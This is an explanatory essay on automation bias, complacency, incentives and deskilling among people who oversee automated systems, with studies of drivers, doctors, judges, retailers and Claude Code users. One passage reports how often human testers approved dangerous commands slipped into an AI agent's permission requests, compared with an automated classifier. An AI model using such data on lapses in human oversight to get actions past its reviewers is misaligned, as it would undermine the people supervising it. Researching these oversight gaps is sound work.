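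Near the threshold, a slightly better system leads to more missed errors. When the error rate falls from 1.3 to 1.2 per cent, the number of missed errors per 1,000 cases rises from 2.6 to 12. A researcher who measured the share of errors that users accept would see it jump from 20 to 100 per cent and might report a severe bias, although every user had chosen the cheaper policy.

The threshold also depends on the other three quantities. An employer who holds staff accountable for mistakes raises L for them. A user who becomes less skilled at recognising errors has a lower d, and if d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double to 2.5 per cent. A user who knows which cases matter most can check only those. If a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, for instance, checking saves time on average at any error rate above 0.125 per cent.

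In practice users have to estimate p, and a short run of good results does not justify stopping. At the 1.25 per cent threshold, a check finds an error only 1 per cent of the time. Someone with no other information would need about 300 consecutive checks without finding an error to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate above the threshold. Few laboratory sessions include that many. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that works correctly, a common situation in this research. A participant who has relaxed by then may have done so too early, even if relaxing would eventually have been right.

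Checking also helps the user notice when the system has changed, a benefit the formula leaves out. Someone who never checks may not notice that an update has raised the error rate from 1 to 5 per cent. Checking a random 50 of every 1,000 cases would take 50 minutes and find an average of 2 errors at the higher rate and 0.4 at the lower one. Missing the change would waste an extra 3,000 minutes per 1,000 cases, so stopping checks altogether is usually a mistake, even when p is below the threshold.

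### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued in the early 2000s that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time, so they will miss some faults even with the best possible schedule. If a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and the best schedule allows one look every 30 seconds, a person following it will miss two faults in three. Checking infrequently is a bias only if the person checks less often than is optimal, so researchers have to work out the optimal rate before they can call anyone complacent.

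The definition of complacency as monitoring less than the error rate and the stakes warrant already includes Moray's condition, but the definition of automation bias does not. A user who stops checking at an error rate of 1 per cent will accept wrong outputs that a minute's work would have caught. This counts as automation bias, but the user is not complacent.

Some researchers have answered Moray by comparing people's monitoring with an optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out the best way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to any other way. In data from earlier experiments, the penalties were higher for participants whose automation was constant and highly reliable, so by this standard they monitored badly.

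However, the result depends on how the model defines the best schedule for looking. In the flight model, that schedule is the same however reliable the automation is, so looking less often at a more reliable system is a mistake. Under the formula p·d·L > c, doing so might be right. The two models account for the downsides of looking in different ways, and participants may have had other downsides in mind.

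Manzey's group in Berlin used another standard, counting checking as complete only if a person looked at every reading needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. This standard is useful because researchers can record exactly which readings people opened. But it measures how thoroughly people check, and full checking is the best policy only if it is worth the time.

In one experiment, people lost almost nothing by checking less. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while also looking for people in four photographs from a simulated drone. The students could see only one task's display at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" on each of 100 ten-second trials. It was right in 70 per cent of its "danger" calls and 84 per cent of its "safe" calls. Nobody told the students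 these figures, but they received feedback on their performance after every trial.

| Trials | Alarms followed without a check | "Safe" verdicts accepted without a check | Tracking score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 156 | 102 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 182 | 99 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 200 | 100 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 202 | 99 |

The students checked less and less, but their total score rose by about 17 per cent between the first quarter and the last. Someone who followed the aid every time would have been right on 80 of the 100 trials. At up to 5 points per correct detection, that would have earned them up to 100 points per quarter for detection. The students earned 102 in the quarter when they checked most, so their checks had hardly improved on the aid. They gained more by watching the circle, although some of that improvement must have come from practice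 with the joystick.

On average, the students were also more willing to accept a "safe" verdict unchecked than an alarm, as the formula predicts, because alarms were wrong nearly twice as often. But individual students differed widely. By the last quarter, 20 of the 41 accepted "safe" verdicts unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time, and 6 did so less than 10 per cent of the time. For alarms, 15 or 16 students were at each extreme. Both extremes could have been best only if checking was much more burdensome for some students than for others.

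People can have good reasons to check less as they gain experience with a system. An experiment in which people check less over time is evidence of growing complacency only if the researchers also show that the skipped checks would have been worth making.

### Attention that declines without a choice

The formula only covers whether people decide to check. People who do check can still miss an error in front of them, and two well-known effects make this more likely.

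One reason is that attention declines over time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Rich, Lowe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions* that partly automated systems have created many jobs like this, such as controlling trains and aircraft, where people must stay attentive but rarely have to respond.

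Professional experience does not prevent these lapses. The aviation psychologist Stephen Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler asked 16 commercial jet pilots to monitor a simulated routine flight in which automation navigated and steered. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, they found several reasons for the pilots' lapses: uninterrupted monitoring is draining, interruptions relieve the monotony but cause lapses of their own, and people's minds wander even when nothing interrupts them.

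The other effect depends on how often targets appear, not on how long a person has been watching. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images in a laboratory version of baggage screening missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare.

Part of the rare-target effect may be sensible. Someone unsure whether an output is wrong should take into account how rare errors are. To minimise the expected cost, they should reject the output only when the evidence is stronger than

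((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

Here, the strength of evidence against an output means how many times more likely that evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the strength needed to flag an output is 19 at an error rate of 5 per cent and 99 at a rate of 1 per cent. A careful person will therefore let more doubtful cases through as errors become rarer. But if missing an error is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the strength needed at 1 per cent is only about 1, so a person who still demands overwhelming evidence is making a mistake.

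Both effects lower d, which can change whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose the error rate is 1.5 per cent and the other figures are as before. A check that catches 80 per cent of errors (d = 0.8) takes 1 minute and saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. If long hours or rare errors reduce d to 0.5, the same check saves only 0.75 minutes. The user would then be right to stop checking, but only because their attention had already declined.

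Researchers can distinguish a choice to check less from a lapse in attention by recording whether people looked at the evidence and whether they noticed what it showed. Manzey and colleagues found that some people who made errors of commission had checked only part of the information, while others had looked at information that contradicted the aid and still followed it. In the second group, some seemed to discount what they had seen, and others paid too little attention to take it in. Telling this group to check more would probably not help, since they had already checked.

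### Drivers, doctors and programmers

Most of this evidence comes from people who used an aid for a few hours at most. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, lent volunteers partly automated cars for about a month. The cars steered and kept their distance from the car in front, but drivers had to watch the road and be ready to take over. As the weeks passed, drivers became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or use their phones while the system was on.

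One strength of the study is that it followed the same drivers using the same system in ordinary traffic, so it provides direct evidence that practice can reduce monitoring. It is harder to say whether the drivers monitored too little, because a single glance at a phone is very unlikely to lead to a crash, but the loss would be enormous if it did. The drivers also could learn little about this risk from experience, since a month without an accident doesn't show whether a habit is safe.

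*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, that tested whether training in AI protects doctors from automation bias. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant errors planted in them. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

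The result shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to bad advice, but not whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The comparison also measures more than automation bias. Physicians with error-free suggestions had useful help that the others lacked in the affected cases, so the two groups' scores could differ even if nobody followed advice they could have recognised as wrong. The trial also did not follow the physicians as they learnt where this system failed.

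Programmers who supervise AI agents provide evidence from much longer use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses data from Claude Code, the AI company's program that writes and runs code for users. At the time, the program asked by default for permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions.

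Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the program starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience, intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

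Interruptions are also a poor measure of checking. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for them, only 32 per cent were to correct the program or give it missing technical context. Another 17 per cent occurred because the program was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. The data cannot show how many errors users should have stopped but did not.

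It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from practice. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have wanted more automation from the start. Meanwhile the program improved, and if p fell, users were right to check less. Among Anthropic's own staff, the program's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

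Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested whether people catch dangerous actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, so the text usually contained enough evidence to recognise the danger.

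The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Their attention may have declined, or they may have learnt that the requests were almost always harmless. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who approved things fastest. Even early in a session, testers let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue and experience during the session cannot explain most of the failure.

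The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects. A destructive command would not have harmed them, so their L was close to zero. The study cannot distinguish people who approved without reading from people who read the command and missed the danger. Anthropic ran it while deciding to replace manual approval with automated review as the default, and the results support that decision. Independent researchers would need to repeat it with people working on code that matters to them.

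Anthropic's usage records suggest that people check more closely when they expect to gain more from it. Users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A bad plan can waste hours, and a plan is easier to judge than a line of system commands, so under the formula, plans are worth checking more closely. However, the rejection rate also depends on how often users find something to reject, and they may dislike many plans that contain no error.

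### Where the lasting part matters most

The decision to check depends mostly on the situation, as described by p, d, L and c, and it should change when they do. If better software cut the time for a check from a minute to six seconds, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 1.25 to 0.125 per cent, and a user who had sensibly stopped checking would have reason to start again. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency appears when tasks compete for attention supports this view, since a busy person gives up more by checking. Evidence that handing back control at intervals prevents complacency also supports it. Practice alone need not increase checking, because a user who learns that errors are rare may also learn that most checks are wasted.

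There is better evidence that the decline of attention and the tendency to miss rare targets are structural. Both appear in different kinds of work, and the airline pilots' lapses suggest that professional experience does not remove them. The evidence is good but incomplete, because the size of both effects depends on how long people watch and how rare the errors are, and few studies have followed people for months with pay and feedback that reward every error they catch.

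These limits cause the most trouble when errors are rare and very serious. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a missed error wastes 2,000 minutes. With d at 0.8, a one-minute check saves 1.6 minutes on average, so the user should check every case. But they will catch only one error per 1,250 checks, and they must read all the correct outputs as carefully as the wrong one. If their attention slips until d falls below 0.5, each check takes more time than it saves on average, even though a missed error still wastes 2,000 minutes. More practice or a stronger wish to be careful is unlikely to keep d high under those conditions.

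## How incentives and blame shape reliance at work

The value of checking an automated system's output depends on how much harm a missed error would do. At work, most of that harm usually falls on a patient, a customer or the employer. The person who decides whether to check bears only the consequences the organisation passes on, such as a reprimand or lost pay. An organisation can therefore make it sensible for its staff to rely on automation too much or too little.

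### When following the system is the safe choice

Suppose a worker disagrees with a system and thinks there is a probability q that the system is wrong. Following a wrong output would bring the worker blame F, and overriding a correct one would bring blame V. Someone who wants to minimise blame overrides the system when q·F > (1 − q)·V, which means when

q > V/(F + V)

| What managers blame | F | V | The worker overrides when q is above |
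|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Wrong overrides nine times as heavily | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Only wrong overrides | 0 | 1 | Never |

In the second row, a worker who is 80 per cent sure that the system is wrong will still follow it. This counts as automation bias, but the worker noticed the evidence of the error and judged it correctly, so training in spotting errors would not change the decision.

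If managers blame workers only for bad outcomes, as in the first row, following the system does not protect workers from blame. They then follow whichever judgement they think is better, their own or the system's, and those who overrate their own will override the system too often.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The report attributes this partly to a belief that the system could not fail. Blame may also have encouraged the organisation to trust the software, because as long as managers accepted its figures, the sub-postmasters were held responsible for the missing money rather than the Post Office.

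Legal liability alone may not make people careful. US drivers are often considered responsible for a crash even when the car was steering. Yet Tesla's then president wrote in 2016 that he had missed motorway exits while using the company's Autopilot because he was busy with emails and calls. Drivers face liability only after a crash, and most inattentive journeys end safely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that, among other changes, suspends the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. This penalty comes much sooner than liability, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita considered its effect still unclear.

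### Workload and the wish to keep discretion

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employers who introduce decision software often expect staff to decide faster, while still holding them responsible for the results. Suppose a clerk decides 48 cases in an eight-hour day, and the employer installs the software and raises the target to 96. If a proper review takes eight minutes and accepting the software's suggestion takes two, the clerk can meet the target only by accepting the suggestion without review in at least 48 cases. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that productivity targets and scarce time push staff to accept suggestions routinely, even without cognitive bias.

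Pressure can also lead employees to avoid automated systems. Adensamer and colleagues describe a study of criminal courts and web journalism by the sociologist Angèle Christin, in which managers praised new algorithms while employees avoided them as much as possible and relied on their own judgement. Employees usually have no part in choosing the systems they have to use, so ignoring one may be a way to keep control over their work. Other staff accept a system's decisions without question when they have little say.

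*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending, argues that many researchers assume without evidence that officials follow such tools uncritically. Laboratory participants, unlike judges, have no professional discretion to defend, so their behavior may not show how officials respond to these tools.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether accountability reduces automation bias. They used a simulated flight task. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes the task in an earlier experiment with 80 students. In that experiment, the students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a danger zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended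 actions.

Over 100 events, the automated aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked only 0.2 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that their instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, below the actual 94 per cent, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain their errors.

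*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants made fewer errors of omission and commission, and performed better overall, when they had to justify their strategies and results. It worked to hold them accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Accountability was less effective with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on some of the airline pilots in a flight simulation, and it made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day. However, pilots who said they felt more accountable checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link among students and pilots. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable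 and check more, so the link does not show that making people feel accountable would change their behaviour.

Accountability can also help when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

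Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), cites a 1999 review of research on how people justify themselves to others. The review found that, in most situations, accountability helped most when people learnt before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. Employees usually do know what their managers think, so having to justify decisions to a manager who wants them to follow the software may make them follow it more.

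Wilkins also points out that the few studies of accountability and automation were mostly short, with an authority figure present, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. In his own experiment, 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not clearly in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. The experiment did not measure automation bias, so it does not show whether accountability prevents that bias when no supervisor is watching.

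### Kentucky's judges

Field studies can follow people for longer, but they rarely assign anyone at random. In 2011 Kentucky required a risk assessment in bail decisions, which set the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Defendants with a low or moderate risk of missing court or being rearrested would now be released without paying money by default, but judges could overrule this.

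In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small rise in releases, and both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

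The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 per cent. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

Blame could explain this even if the judges believed the risk scores. Suppose a defendant has a 10 per cent chance of committing a crime if released. A judge expects 12 units of blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime, and 1 unit for detaining someone who would not have. The expected blame is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 for release and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for detention, so the judge detains the defendant. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame for a crime committed after release, the expected blame for release falls to 0.6, and the judge releases the defendant.

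Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, in which the recommendations judges received changed but the risk predictions stayed the same. The change affected the judges' decisions, which is evidence that recommendations matter apart from the information in the scores. Protection from blame would explain the result, but so would convenience, if judges with heavy caseloads accept a default. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes large urban courts in which judges lack both information and time.

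It is harder to explain why judges returned to their old habits. Criminal Legal News reports that the law later gave them more leeway and that nobody monitored their overrides, which would make this a response to changed conditions. But judges may also have learnt from the results, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime before trial rose along with releases. Like the bank staff in the earlier example, they would have seen only the mistakes they made by releasing people.

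Turnover among judges could also have contributed. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. With differences that large, turnover could change a court's average considerably even if no individual judge behaved differently. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the same judges returned to their earlier behaviour.

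Stevenson's results are strong evidence that an early change in reliance can be misleading, because a study that stopped after a few months would have missed the later decline.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara also kept to old habits, though blame may explain less of their behaviour. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied software that recommends price cuts during clearance sales. The software raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 pilot, but when Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers ignored its recommendations too often. The study covers seven sales campaigns of about 10 to 12 weeks each. In every country, one manager set prices with a small committee, usually once a week.

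Before they had the software, managers looked mainly at how soon stock would run out, and merged price categories to have fewer decisions to make. They kept using these rules once they had it. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week of remaining stock was associated with a 2.3 per cent increase in the probability that managers departed from the software's recommendation, and with 10.8 per cent larger departures.

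Workload had opposite effects in different parts of the business. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra price to set was associated with a 6.8 per cent increase in the probability of overruling the software. Franchise managers tended weakly to follow it more when they had more prices to set. Being busy can lead people to hand over decisions or to fall back on a familiar rule, which might help explain why studies of time pressure disagree.

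Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this had no significant effect. It later added a reference point so that they could tell whether a figure was good. Together, the two changes raised franchise managers' adherence by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and overall revenue also rose. Managers of Zara's own stores, who had already begun to take the measure into account, increased their adherence only slightly, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

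Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca say managers overrode the software because they were attached to the old method and paid too much attention to stock, not because of misaligned costs or incentives. Fear of punishment is also an unlikely explanation, since Zara had deliberately left managers free to overrule the software. The habit survived several campaigns but weakened when the display changed, which suggests a situational bias that does not depend on blame. Such a habit can last a long time despite experience. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory system more than 80 per cent of the time after a year.

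### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Field studies can seldom show whether people follow a system's errors, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Workers at the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to order an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, using information such as earlier welfare cases, criminal history and health records.

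For each child, the tool estimates the chance of placement outside the home and the chance of another call about the child. Workers see the highest score for any child on either measure. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off. They excluded families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017.

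The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, probably because the county could not handle more, but the tool changed which cases they chose. They investigated 71 per cent of the cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, up from 58 per cent before the tool. The rise was sudden and lasted through the 17 months of data.

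They did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. They corrected more strongly for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They were as likely to investigate high-risk cases whose displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as those the tool had marked correctly.

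Later decisions suggest the workers were right to do this. When social workers visited the families in this middle group, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The study does not rule out automation bias. Workers investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had marked by mistake, and some of those investigations may have happened only because of the mark. Others may have been justified, because a case with a correct score of 17 can still be serious. Workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high but below the top range. The recalculated score is only what the model should have displayed, so it does not show which children were in danger.

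The result is more surprising given the approval rule, which made closing a marked case harder than investigating it. Workers still closed about a third of these cases. Asking a supervisor takes effort, but it also lets the worker share the blame if the decision turns out badly, so the rule may have discouraged overrides less than it seems.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They think it also helped that the workers had learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation, and they ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

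### Similar weapons under different rules

The Georgetown report compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify aircraft and missiles, choose targets and fire without human input, but people can also make these decisions. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured its sailors' judgement.

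Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Reviewers later criticised the training for relying on rote drills instead of developing judgement. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in allied aircraft. In some, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Cummings adds that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and that the displays were confusing.

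On AEGIS ships, several qualified sailors help identify a possible target, and a training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of one such ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame the extreme stress of fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out from successive readings.

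The comparison makes it plausible that rules and training affect which errors people make. It can't show how large the effect is, because the report doesn't include how often either system erred or how often people caught the errors. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learnt. The two services also recruit different people and face different threats, and the incidents happened 15 years apart.

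Aircraft makers have also differed in how much authority they give pilots. Airbus sets hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's limits warn pilots but let them continue. Both have good safety records, and both have had crashes in which pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. The report concludes that neither approach is inherently better, provided that the company applies it consistently and explains it to users.

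### Incentives, staff and private knowledge

Staff selection could produce several of these differences even if incentives had no effect. People who dislike software may leave a workplace that forces them to use it, which raises average reliance among the remaining staff even if no individual has changed. Selection is a serious alternative explanation for differences between organisations, but a weaker one for the hotline, where behaviour changed sharply in the month the tool arrived. It cannot explain the results of the accountability experiments if the students who had to justify their decisions were chosen at random, as is usual in such experiments.

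Private knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a worker may be right to override a model when they have information it lacks. Researchers can test for this by checking whether overrides lead to better results. Overrides at the hotline seem to have done so, at least when scores were too low. At Zara, adherence and revenue rose together, so many of the earlier overrides were probably mistakes. Judging the Kentucky results this way requires deciding how much additional crime would justify keeping more people in jail.

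The student experiments are good evidence that automation bias depends partly on the situation, at least over an hour or so. The field studies suggest the same is true over months and years, but none of them changed a condition and then restored it. An employer could do this by requiring written reasons for overrides in alternate months. If incentives matter, staff should override the system less in those months and more in the others. If reliance stays the same after the requirement ends, habit or selection would be a better explanation.

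## How long use changes a person's skill and judgement

Restoring a skill that staff have lost takes longer than changing a rule or an incentive, which an employer can do in a day. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the practice people need for the rare occasions when they must step in. An experienced operator of an industrial process brings its output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Such skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like an inexperienced operator. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they must diagnose the fault as well as control the process. Automation may therefore increase the need for training.

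### How skill loss can feed on itself

Losing practice can also make it sensible to rely more on the machine. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check takes one minute, a missed error wastes 100 minutes, and the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. Checking then saves time on average only if the user's checks catch more than half of the errors.

An experienced user starts at a rate of 80 per cent. Judging cases without the machine would keep them there, but checking its output gives less practice and supports a rate of only 40 per cent. Without any checking, the rate would eventually fall to zero. Each month the user's rate moves a tenth of the way towards the level their current practice supports.

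| Months of use | Detection rate | Minutes saved by a one-minute check | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.60 | Checks |
| 6 | 61% | 1.23 | Checks |
| 12 | 51% | 1.03 | Checks |
| 14 | 49% | 0.98 | Stops checking |
| 26 | 14% | 0.28 | Does not check |

Suppose an update raises the system's error rate to 5 per cent in month 26. A check by someone with the original skill would save 4 minutes, but this user's check would save only 0.7. Following the machine still takes this user less time overall, although the machine has become much worse. Each monthly decision made sense for the cases at hand, but it left out the value of keeping the skill for later.

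These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much practice users get from checking. If checking gave them enough practice to sustain a detection rate of 60 per cent instead of 40, they would never have reason to stop checking. To show that the whole loop occurs, researchers would have to find that use lowers people's unaided ability, that they then catch fewer of the machine's errors, and that they respond by relying on it more. The most direct evidence is about unaided ability.

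### Colonoscopies without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

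A study at four Polish centres examined whether doctors' rate of finding adenomas during colonoscopies without AI changed after the centres introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. From then on, the system was active only on some dates. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

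The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is uncertain.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a change in the mix of patients or a longer trend could explain the result. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 between the periods, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent. These differences probably do not explain the fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, because adjusting for age and sex made it larger, at 31 per cent compared with 27 per cent in the raw figures.

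Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once examinations with AI are included. Hurried or tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. Data from similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

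Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled less when the AI was on. Someone used to waiting for the AI's marker might keep looking that way when the AI is off. Such a habit should fade soon after the AI is removed, whereas a lost skill would need practice to return.

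It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the data are also compatible with a fall of nearly half.

### What happened after the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Some of the doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the others had performed between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

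| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate of finding polyps differed significantly before and after the AI period. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in Poland, 0.69, is below that interval, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

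Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss might disappear once doctors stop using AI. The loss would then be situational in the sense used for the biases. However, the Norwegian trial did not test the doctors without AI during the middle period, so it cannot show that they lost anything and then recovered. It also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a similar loss if the Polish doctors mainly missed smaller ones.

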